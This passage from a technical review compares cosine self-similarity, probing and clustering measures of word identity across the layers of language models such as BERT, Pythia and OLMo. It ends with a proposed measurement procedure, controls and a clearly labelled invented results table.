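The F1 score rose by 4 percentage points from layer 1 to layer 2 (layers are renumbered here from 1 to 12), the largest gain between neighbouring layers. The score kept rising with depth but levelled off, and layers 11 and 12 added little.

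Zhao and colleagues also varied how much of the surrounding text BERT received. When it received only the target word, all layers performed similarly badly, so the improvement with depth depends on context. The first few words on either side helped most. In "The Azande speak Zande", the word "speak" is enough to show that "Zande" is a language and not a people.

The layer where a word's vectors vary most may not be the layer that adds most to its interpretation. Ethayarajh's adjusted scores fall from the bottom of BERT to the top, while Zhao and colleagues' classifiers gain most near the bottom and almost nothing at the top. The extra variation in the upper layers could come from a dominant coordinate, or from information that helps BERT restore words but does not distinguish these 34 classes. Zhao and colleagues favour the second explanation.

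The levelling off could also reflect a limit of the task. Some contexts don't reveal the class, as in a sentence that says only that an actor "had been in Goodfellas". Others contain rare words that BERT splits into uninformative pieces, such as "glutamate". If such cases account for most of the remaining errors, the top layers could be interpreting words better in ways the test cannot detect.

Voita and colleagues' results for grammar suggest a decline rather than a plateau. They labelled words with supertags, detailed grammatical categories that record what a word combines with on its left and right. In the masked model, neighbouring vectors became less likely to share a supertag in the higher layers. In the left-to-right model, information about the left-hand part of the tag increased and then decreased, while information about the right-hand part increased. But this test relies on distances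 between vectors, so a trained classifier could still recover grammatical information after it stops determining which vectors are close.

### Averages that work as static vectors

Zhao and colleagues also averaged each word's vectors over all its labelled occurrences and tested the averages as static embeddings.

| Static vectors | F1 on semantic classes |
|---|---|
| Random | 0.267 |
| BERT's stored input vectors | 0.652 |
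| GloVe | 0.680 |
| Skip-gram, trained on Wiki-PSE | 0.787 |
| BERT averages, layer 7 | 0.791 |
| BERT averages, layers 10 and 11 | 0.808 |
| BERT averages, layer 12 | 0.805 |

The best averages come from layers that score as highly context-specific on the adjusted cosine. Even in these layers, what a word's occurrences have in common reveals more about its possible meanings than the stored input vector does. Zhao and colleagues suggest that BERT's success may owe more to its powerful way of learning representations than to contextualisation.

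We can't answer that question from the scores, because the static and contextual tests differ. An averaged vector for "Airheads" gets a perfect score if the classifiers assign it to both "food" and "art", while a contextual vector must be assigned the class that fits its sentence. The best contextual scores, at almost 0.85, are only slightly higher than the best static ones, but the contextual task is harder in a way that matters for using language.

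The table also shows the opposite trend to Ethayarajh's study, in which static vectors from BERT's first layer did better than those from its upper layers. Ethayarajh used each word's first principal component and compared these vectors directly on word benchmarks, while Zhao and colleagues used averages and trained classifiers on them. Training can reduce the influence of a dominant coordinate, which may explain the difference. This explanation fits Timkey and van Schijndel's finding that, after correction, the last layers matched human similarity ratings about as well as the middle ones.

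Zhao and colleagues also trained BERT further on identifying parts of speech, then applied their original semantic-class classifiers to its top layer. The F1 score fell from 0.835 to 0.072. New classifiers trained on the altered vectors scored 0.735, so most of the information about semantic classes had survived, but in directions that the old classifiers could not use.

### Word and context in newer studies

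*Everyone Was Right* divides the variation in a layer's vectors into parts due to the word, its grammatical class and its context. It covers six left-to-right models from two families, Pythia and OPT-BabyLM. The researchers chose 78 word forms, such as "walk", that occur at least ten times as a noun and at least ten times as a verb. They divided every coordinate by its standard deviation so that no single dimension could dominate the result.

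The decomposition uses averages. The average of all occurrences of "walk", minus the overall average, gives the word part. The difference between nouns and verbs in general gives the class part. Whatever is specific to "walk" as a verb, beyond these two, is the interaction. The rest of an occurrence's vector depends on the particular context. At the deepest layer, the shares of the total variation were:

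| Model | Word | Class | Interaction | Particular context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-BabyLM 125M | 36.3% | 3.1% | 4.2% | 56.4% |
| OPT-BabyLM 350M | 31.2% | 2.5% | 4.7% | 61.6% |
| OPT-BabyLM 1.3B | 25.8% | 1.5% | 3.2% | 69.5% |
| Pythia 160M | 22.4% | 2.5% | 7.5% | 67.6% |
| Pythia 410M | 20.3% | 3.0% | 7.6% | 69.1% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 18.8% | 2.4% | 6.8% | 72.0% |

The word's share is closely related to normalised self-similarity. The share is well above zero in all six models, which fits Timkey and van Schijndel's conclusion that word identity is still present in the top layer. In both families, it is lower in larger models.

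A 19% share does not necessarily make the word hard to recover. If the word and context parts were at right angles, as in the simple one-layer model described earlier, the context part would be about twice as long as the word part, but a linear map could still identify every word. Each of the 78 words also serves as both noun and verb, so their contexts probably vary more than those of most words.

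A second set of 49 nouns, which occur as both subject and object, gave similar results, with word shares of 25% to 38%. These totals describe only the deepest layer, so they don't show at which layer context begins to outweigh the word.

The interaction part, however, rose from less than 1% of the combined word, class and interaction parts at layer 0 to between 5% and 24% at the top layer. To test whether it contained anything useful, the researchers removed the word part and the general noun–verb direction, then trained a classifier on what remained. In the largest Pythia model, the classifier distinguished noun uses from verb uses of the same word 94% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

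This is direct evidence that the vectors gain grammatical information beyond the word itself. Counting shared directions would miss this information, because the noun–verb difference partly varies from word to word. A prediction from the preceding word's vector accounted for at most 21% of the interaction at the deepest layer, so most of it isn't simply carried over from the previous position.

In *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, Balogh (2026) splits each vector x in the 24-layer GPT-2 Medium into the token's input vector e and a contextual part c = x − e. The input vector has a length of about 3.1. The contextual part grows in length from 6.3 at layer 1 to 9.7 at layer 23, and its cosine with the input vector is about −0.35. Balogh takes the negative cosine to suggest that context actively overwrites the token's identity.

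Subtraction alone can produce a cosine of about −0.35. If x is at right angles to e, the cosine between e and c = x − e is −|e|/|c|. With Balogh's lengths, that is −0.49 at layer 1 and −0.32 at layer 23. A cosine of about −0.35 is therefore roughly what one would expect if the layer's vector had little to do with the direction of its input vector, and it doesn't require the layer's vector to point away from the input vector.

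Not everything in c is due to context. Even the first word of a text has a non-zero c, because each layer's feed-forward network transforms the word itself. Balogh also says the vectors were taken after a normalisation step that rescales them, which may explain some of the growth in length. The figures show that the original input direction becomes less prominent, but not whether a linear map could still recover the token.

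### From context to prediction

Haim and McNamee (2026), in *Emergent Causal–Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models*, study Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They separate variation due to context from variation due to the word by comparing two sets of tokens. In one set, every token is the full stop at the end of a text, so any variation comes from context. In the other, every token is the fourth from the end of a text, and both word and context vary. Each set is drawn from 1,000 texts, either 15 or 500 to 600 tokens long.

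Their measure is the participation ratio, which estimates how many directions the variation occupies. If λᵢ is the variance along direction i,

Participation ratio = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ².

Two directions with equal variance give a ratio of 2. If their variances are 9 and 1, the ratio is 100/82, or about 1.2. The ratio doesn't measure the total amount of variation, so it can be high even when a word's occurrences are nearly identical.

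For the full stops, the ratio rose and fell in the early layers, then stayed stable. For the varying tokens, it had a broader profile across layers, often with several peaks. Texts in their original order generally gave higher ratios than the same texts with the words shuffled, so coherent context adds directions of variation. The patterns were different in untrained models, so the architecture alone does not produce those seen in trained models.

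Full stops may not be typical words, however. In Llama 2 7B, the first full stop in a text has massive activations. A 15-token text probably contains only one full stop, so the same effect could influence the measurements on short texts if it occurs in these newer models. Scaling every vector to length 1, as Haim and McNamee do, reduces the influence of extreme lengths but leaves the affected vectors pointing in unusual directions.

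Their second experiment tests what information the models use. They asked questions such as which month comes four months after January, and altered the vectors in one layer at a time. To change "January" into "February", they added the difference between the average vectors for the two months. Doing this in roughly the first two thirds of the layers shifted the answer, but doing it later had little effect. Changing the vector at the last token, from which the model predicts its answer, worked mainly in the final third. Two other tasks, with days of the week and clock times, gave the same pattern.

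This result shows another limit of recovery tests. A word may remain recoverable at its own position in the upper layers even though changing it there no longer affects the answer. By then, the last token has presumably received the information needed for the answer. The finding concerns short arithmetic questions, and in a longer text, later tokens might still use the word's vector at higher layers.

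In the final third of the layers, the angle between two vectors also indicated how similar the models' next-token predictions were, while differences in length were largely unrelated to prediction. This suggests that if "dog" has low self-similarity at the top of a left-to-right model, with vectors pointing in very different directions in two sentences, the model probably expects different words to follow. The result agrees with Voita and colleagues' finding that information about the next token grows through the layers while information about the current one fades.

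Osman and colleagues found a similarly late drop in same-noun neighbours in Qwen3-8B. The two studies suggest that a left-to-right model reorganises its vectors around the next word only after a large share of its layers. They used different models and measures, so they do not show that both changes happen at the same layer.

### A parallel in speech

A masked objective seems to have a similar effect on models that process sound. Pasad, Chou and Livescu studied wav2vec 2.0 in *Layer-wise Analysis of a Self-supervised Speech Representation Model* (2021). The model converts a recording into short-term sound features and passes them through a transformer. It is trained to pick the true content of a masked stretch of sound from a set of alternatives.

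Pasad and colleagues used canonical correlation analysis to compare each layer with the sound features at the input. The similarity fell through the lower layers and rose again in the upper ones, although the last two layers often broke the trend. The researchers liken this pattern to the two stages that Voita and colleagues found in text, context encoding followed by reconstruction.

Clustering the vectors also gave an estimate of their mutual information with 500 word labels. In the 24-layer model trained on 60,000 hours of speech, information about the word was highest in layers 12 to 18. Similarity to GloVe vectors, a rough indication of word meaning, was highest in layers 14 to 16. Information about individual speech sounds dipped around the same layers.

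The word curve therefore has the opposite shape to the one for masked text models, where information about the word falls and then recovers. The shapes differ because a text model receives the word as input, while a speech model has to infer it from many short stretches of sound. Word identity in wav2vec 2.0 is thus closer to semantic class in BERT, which the model also has to derive. In both cases, information about the input returns near the top layer.

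Pasad and colleagues also retrained the model to transcribe speech. After retraining, the final few layers no longer returned towards the input and became better at identifying words. Because the architecture and starting model were the same, this is stronger evidence that the training objective matters than a comparison between BERT and GPT-2, which also differ in their training text and in which words they can attend to.

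## Setting up a comparison on one model

Published results often disagree because they come from different models, texts and decoders. Running all three measures on the same vectors removes these differences. The procedure below uses OLMo 3-32B, a left-to-right model with 64 layers and rotary position encoding. Its developer, Ai2, publishes both the weights and the training text, so researchers can check whether a test passage appears in that text. Because layer 0 is exactly static, every measure has a known correct value there.

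### Choosing the words

The mix of words in a sample can change the shape of a curve across layers. In Voita and colleagues' left-to-right and translation models, frequent tokens changed more between layers than rare ones, although in the left-to-right model this difference faded towards the top layers. Parts of speech made up of frequent tokens, such as prepositions and conjunctions, also changed more and had less influence on the vectors of other tokens.

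Suppose that between two layers, self-similarity falls from 0.9 to 0.4 for frequent words and from 0.9 to 0.7 for rare ones. The average then falls to 0.46 in a sample with 80% frequent words, but only to 0.64 in a sample with 20%. Two studies of the same model could therefore report different declines.

Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels*, studied word classes in ten models, including OLMo 3-32B. They took about 800 words in 16 classes and asked each model 150 questions about every word, such as whether it is male or female. They counted a word as informative if the answers about it were far from the average over all words. They put every word into the same 128 sentence templates and averaged the cosines between its vectors. In most layers and models, the vectors of less informative words, which were mostly frequent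 words, varied more.

Frequent words varied more, which helps to explain why stopwords have low self-similarity. All the words appeared in the same test contexts, so the difference cannot come from more varied test sentences, though it could come from more varied contexts in training. The templates produced some ungrammatical sentences, but the result held when Cho and colleagues removed those sentences, and also when they kept only two-token words. They used raw cosine, which is less of a problem here than when comparing layers, because all words in a layer share the same baseline.

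Their word lists also have two problems to avoid. The "frequent" verbs average 415 occurrences per million words and the "frequent" object nouns only 51, so a difference between the two groups could come from word class or from frequency. A language model also chose the words, and its list of rare verbs includes the noun "apoplexy" and the adjective "quixotic".

A better-balanced sample could have 400 words:

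- 40 nouns, 40 verbs and 40 adjectives in each of three fixed frequency bands: 1–10, 10–100 and 100–1,000 occurrences per million words.
- 40 function words as a separate group, because hardly any are rare.

Each group should contain pairs with similar input vectors, such as "was" and "were", because otherwise a layer that keeps only a word's rough meaning could pass the recovery test. For a word like "walk", a part-of-speech tagger can separate the noun uses from the verb uses. Keeping only one of the two prevents the mixture from lowering the word's self-similarity.

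All 400 words should be single tokens. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) uses only words that are single tokens in every model it compares, which is a sensible rule if a second model may be added later. But few rare words are single tokens, so a second sample of two-token words is worth adding.

### Choosing the contexts

The comparison uses 2,000 passages per word, each from a different document, for a total of 800,000 occurrences. Finding enough passages for the rarest words takes about 2 billion words of text. The sample is this large to limit bias in the mutual information estimate. With 1,000 clusters, the standard bias formula puts the overestimate at up to 0.36 bits for this sample, compared with up to 3.6 bits for 200 passages per word.

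Equal numbers of occurrences also simplify the other measures. The chance rate for recovering a word is 1 in 400 (0.25%), the words have an entropy of log₂(400) ≈ 8.64 bits, and self-similarity and its baseline weight all words equally. But the averages no longer describe ordinary text, where a few function words make up a large share of the tokens.

The same 2025 study uses only words in fifth place or later in their sentences, and only sentences absent from the models' training text. Taking words from between the 20th and 120th tokens of a passage avoids the first-position effect and gives the model some context. Every word should have the same spread of positions.

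In a left-to-right model, words after the target don't affect its vector, so deduplication should remove passages that match up to and including the target word, even if they differ afterwards. Cho and colleagues' templates would make a useful second set of contexts. If natural passages and templates give different results for a word, the difference comes from the contexts in which it normally appears.

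### Extracting the vectors

The comparison should use the vector at the end of every layer, after attention and the feed-forward block have added their outputs, because the last layer alone may be unusual. *Decoding silent reading from non-invasive EEG* (2026), for example, takes its contextual vectors from layer 20 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B, assuming that the last layer more strongly reflects expectations about the next token.

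Many models normalise the last layer's vectors before predicting the next token. For many left-to-right models, the Hugging Face Transformers library returns the last layer's vectors after this step and the other layers' vectors without it. Normalisation multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor, which can change cosines sharply but hardly affects what a linear probe can recover. A sudden change in self-similarity at the last layer may therefore come from how the library returns the vectors. The comparison should use the vectors from before normalisation for every layer and report the normalised last layer separately.

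Any start marker that the model normally receives should stay in the input, but all averages should exclude it and other special tokens. Li and Subramani found peak values of about 8,000 in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B but only 30–40 in Llama 3 8B, so a fixed cut-off for unusually long vectors would not work for both. It is worth flagging vectors more than ten times as long as the layer's median instead, and reporting results with and without them.

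For two-token words, the comparison uses the last token's vector, because in a left-to-right model it is the only one of the two computed from the whole word. The choice can also matter in other models. In *Tokenization and Morphology in Multilingual Language Models* (2024), probes for grammatical properties of words in mT5, a multilingual model, were right 82.6% of the time with the last token and 75.3% with the average of all the word's tokens. *Subword Pooling Makes a Difference* (2021) also tests weighted sums and small networks that learn how to combine the tokens. Learned combinations are unsuitable here because they would add training to the cosine measure, which otherwise needs none.

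Using the last piece gives all words that end in the same piece the same vector at layer 0. The EEG study gives the example of "corkscrew", which Llama 3.1 splits into "c", "orks" and "crew". Its layer-0 vector is the vector for "crew". For multi-token words, the correct result at layer 0 is therefore full recovery of the last piece rather than the whole word.

### Running the three measures

Before measuring anything, divide the documents into 70% for training, 15% for deciding when to stop training and 15% for testing, the proportions Brunner and colleagues used. Then, at each layer:

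1. Scale the vectors to length 1. Let m be the mean of one word's n scaled vectors. Its self-similarity is (n|m|² − 1)/(n − 1), which gives the average over all pairs without computing each cosine.
2. Compute the baseline from random pairs of occurrences from different documents, and then the normalised score.
3. Standardise the original vectors, using means and standard deviations from the training documents, and repeat steps 1 and 2.
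4. Train a linear probe on the standardised vectors to assign a probability to each of the 400 words. The share of correct top guesses on the test documents is the recovery rate. Subtracting the probe's average penalty from 8.64 gives the usable information in bits.
5. Group the vectors into 1,000 clusters with k-means, once before and once after standardising, and compute the information that the clusters carry about the word.

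Step 4 standardises the vectors so that stopping training early does not favour directions with large variance. Step 5 allows comparison with Voita and colleagues, but the probe's estimate in bits is easier to interpret. K-means does not use the word labels, so the count table can include all 800,000 occurrences.

### Controls

| Control | Expected result | Result that invalidates a measurement |
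|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 | Self-similarity 1, recovery 100%, 8.64 bits | Any clearly lower value: the extraction is wrong, or k-means has merged words |
| Word labels shuffled across occurrences | Normalised self-similarity 0, recovery 0.25%, cluster information no larger than the expected bias | Recovery above chance: the probe has seen test data |
| Probe that receives only the position | Recovery 0.25% | A higher rate: the sample links words to positions |
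| Average vector of each position subtracted | Little change | A large change: the score partly measured position |
| Untrained network | Not known in advance | The same curve as the trained model: training does not explain the pattern |

Shuffling must break the link between word and label. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a different control, in which each word type keeps one random label in every sentence. Li and Subramani also used this control. On the first contextual layer of ELMo, a linear probe identified parts of speech with 97.2% accuracy and random labels with 71.2%. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its high accuracy on parts of speech is weaker evidence that the layer encodes grammar.

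The random-label control cannot test word recovery, because the control task itself requires recognising words. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that the best way to solve this task is to memorise each word's label, so random-label accuracy is in effect a rough measure of how often the word can be recovered. Hewitt and Liang's figures give an accuracy of 65.2% for ELMo's second layer, which suggests that the word is harder to recover from that layer than from the first.

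Evidence on untrained networks is mixed. Voita and colleagues cite a 2018 finding that words are easier to identify from the representations of untrained recurrent networks than from those of trained ones, and suggest that training causes a network to discard information about its input. But in *Probing via Prompting* (2022), probes were much worse at learning random word labels from an untrained model than from a trained one. The two studies used different architectures and tests, so it is safer to measure OLMo's architecture with random weights, using several seeds.

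A left-to-right model allows one more control. The model computes the vector just before the target without having read the target word, so a probe trained on that vector can only predict the word from context. If this probe does nearly as well as the main one, the words are so predictable from context that a high recovery rate doesn't show that the model has kept them. *Everyone Was Right* uses the preceding vector in a similar way, to estimate how much of the interaction between a word and its grammatical category carries over from the context. In the OPT-BabyLM models, this share reached 44% a quarter of the way up the layers and then fell, so checking only the top layer would have missed the peak.

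### What to report

For each layer, the report should include:

- Cosine: raw self-similarity, the baseline, and the normalised score before and after standardising.
- Recovery: the type of decoder, the candidate words and the chance rate.
- Information: the number of clusters, the sample size, the maximum possible value and the result with shuffled labels.
- Extraction: the layer numbering, the treatment of normalisation and the tokens left out. Feucht and colleagues, for instance, call the input vectors layer −1.

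The chance rate matters because it varies with text length. It was 1.7%, 9% and 2.6% in Brunner and colleagues' three text collections. The comparison should also report recovery separately for each frequency band, because rare words accounted for most of the probe errors Li and Subramani found.

Confidence intervals should come from resampling words rather than occurrences, because 2,000 occurrences of "dog" are not 2,000 independent tests of how a model treats words. To compare two layers, we can draw 400 words at random with replacement, keeping the balance of classes and frequency bands, and compute the difference between the layers. After 1,000 repeats, the interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences. The probe and k-means also need runs with several random seeds. These runs show how stable the measurement is, but not whether a second training run of the model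 would give the same result.

With 65 layers there are 64 neighbouring pairs to compare, and about three would appear to differ at the 5% level by chance. A correction for multiple comparisons guards against this. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) found that averaging all of a text's vectors, instead of using the last one, slightly improved sentiment detection in all three models it tested, but none of these gains was significant after correction for 18 comparisons.

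### Reading an invented table

The numbers below are invented. They show what the procedure might produce at three layers.

| Invented result | Layer 8 | Layer 32 | Layer 56 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw self-similarity | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Baseline | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Normalised self-similarity | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.40 |
| Normalised, after standardising | 0.61 | 0.22 | 0.42 |
| Recovery by linear probe | 99% | 98% | 91% |
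| Cluster information, in bits | 8.1 | 3.6 | 6.4 |
| *Control:* recovery with shuffled labels | 0.25% | 0.26% | 0.24% |
| *Control:* recovery from position alone | 0.26% | 0.26% | 0.26% |
| *Control:* recovery in an untrained network | 99% | 99% | 98% |
| *Control:* normalised self-similarity, position averages subtracted | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.41 |
| *Control:* cluster information, position averages subtracted | 8.1 | 7.5 | 6.5 |

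Cosine similarity and clustering suggest that the model loses most of the word's identity by layer 32 and rebuilds it by layer 56, but the probe can recover the word almost fully at layer 32 and slightly less well at layer 56. Cosine similarity and clustering both depend on the directions in which the vectors vary most, so their agreement is not independent evidence against the probe. Standardising barely changes the cosine result, so a few large coordinates don't explain it.

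Recovery is at chance with shuffled labels, so there is no sign that test data leaked into training. It is also at chance from position alone, so the probe is not using position to guess the word. The 98% recovery at layer 32 is therefore genuine, and the results from the other two measures need explaining.

Subtracting the position averages resolves the conflict. At layer 32, normalised self-similarity rises from 0.16 to 0.54, and cluster information rises from 3.6 to 7.5 bits. Position must have accounted for about 70% of the variance in direction at that layer, since 1 − 0.16/0.54 ≈ 0.70. Vectors for "dog" at different positions pointed in different directions, and k-means grouped vectors largely by position. Information about the word seemed to be lost and then recovered mostly because positional information rose and then fell.

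All three measures fall from layer 8 to layer 56 when position is removed. The drop from 99% to 98% recovery may be too small to distinguish from noise, depending on its confidence interval. The drop to 91% is larger and mostly absent in the untrained network, so training probably caused it.

Subtracting the position averages was safe only because every word had the same spread of positions. If "dog" had appeared mostly near the start of passages and "wolf" mostly near the end, the averages would have contained part of the difference between the two words, and the subtraction would have removed it.
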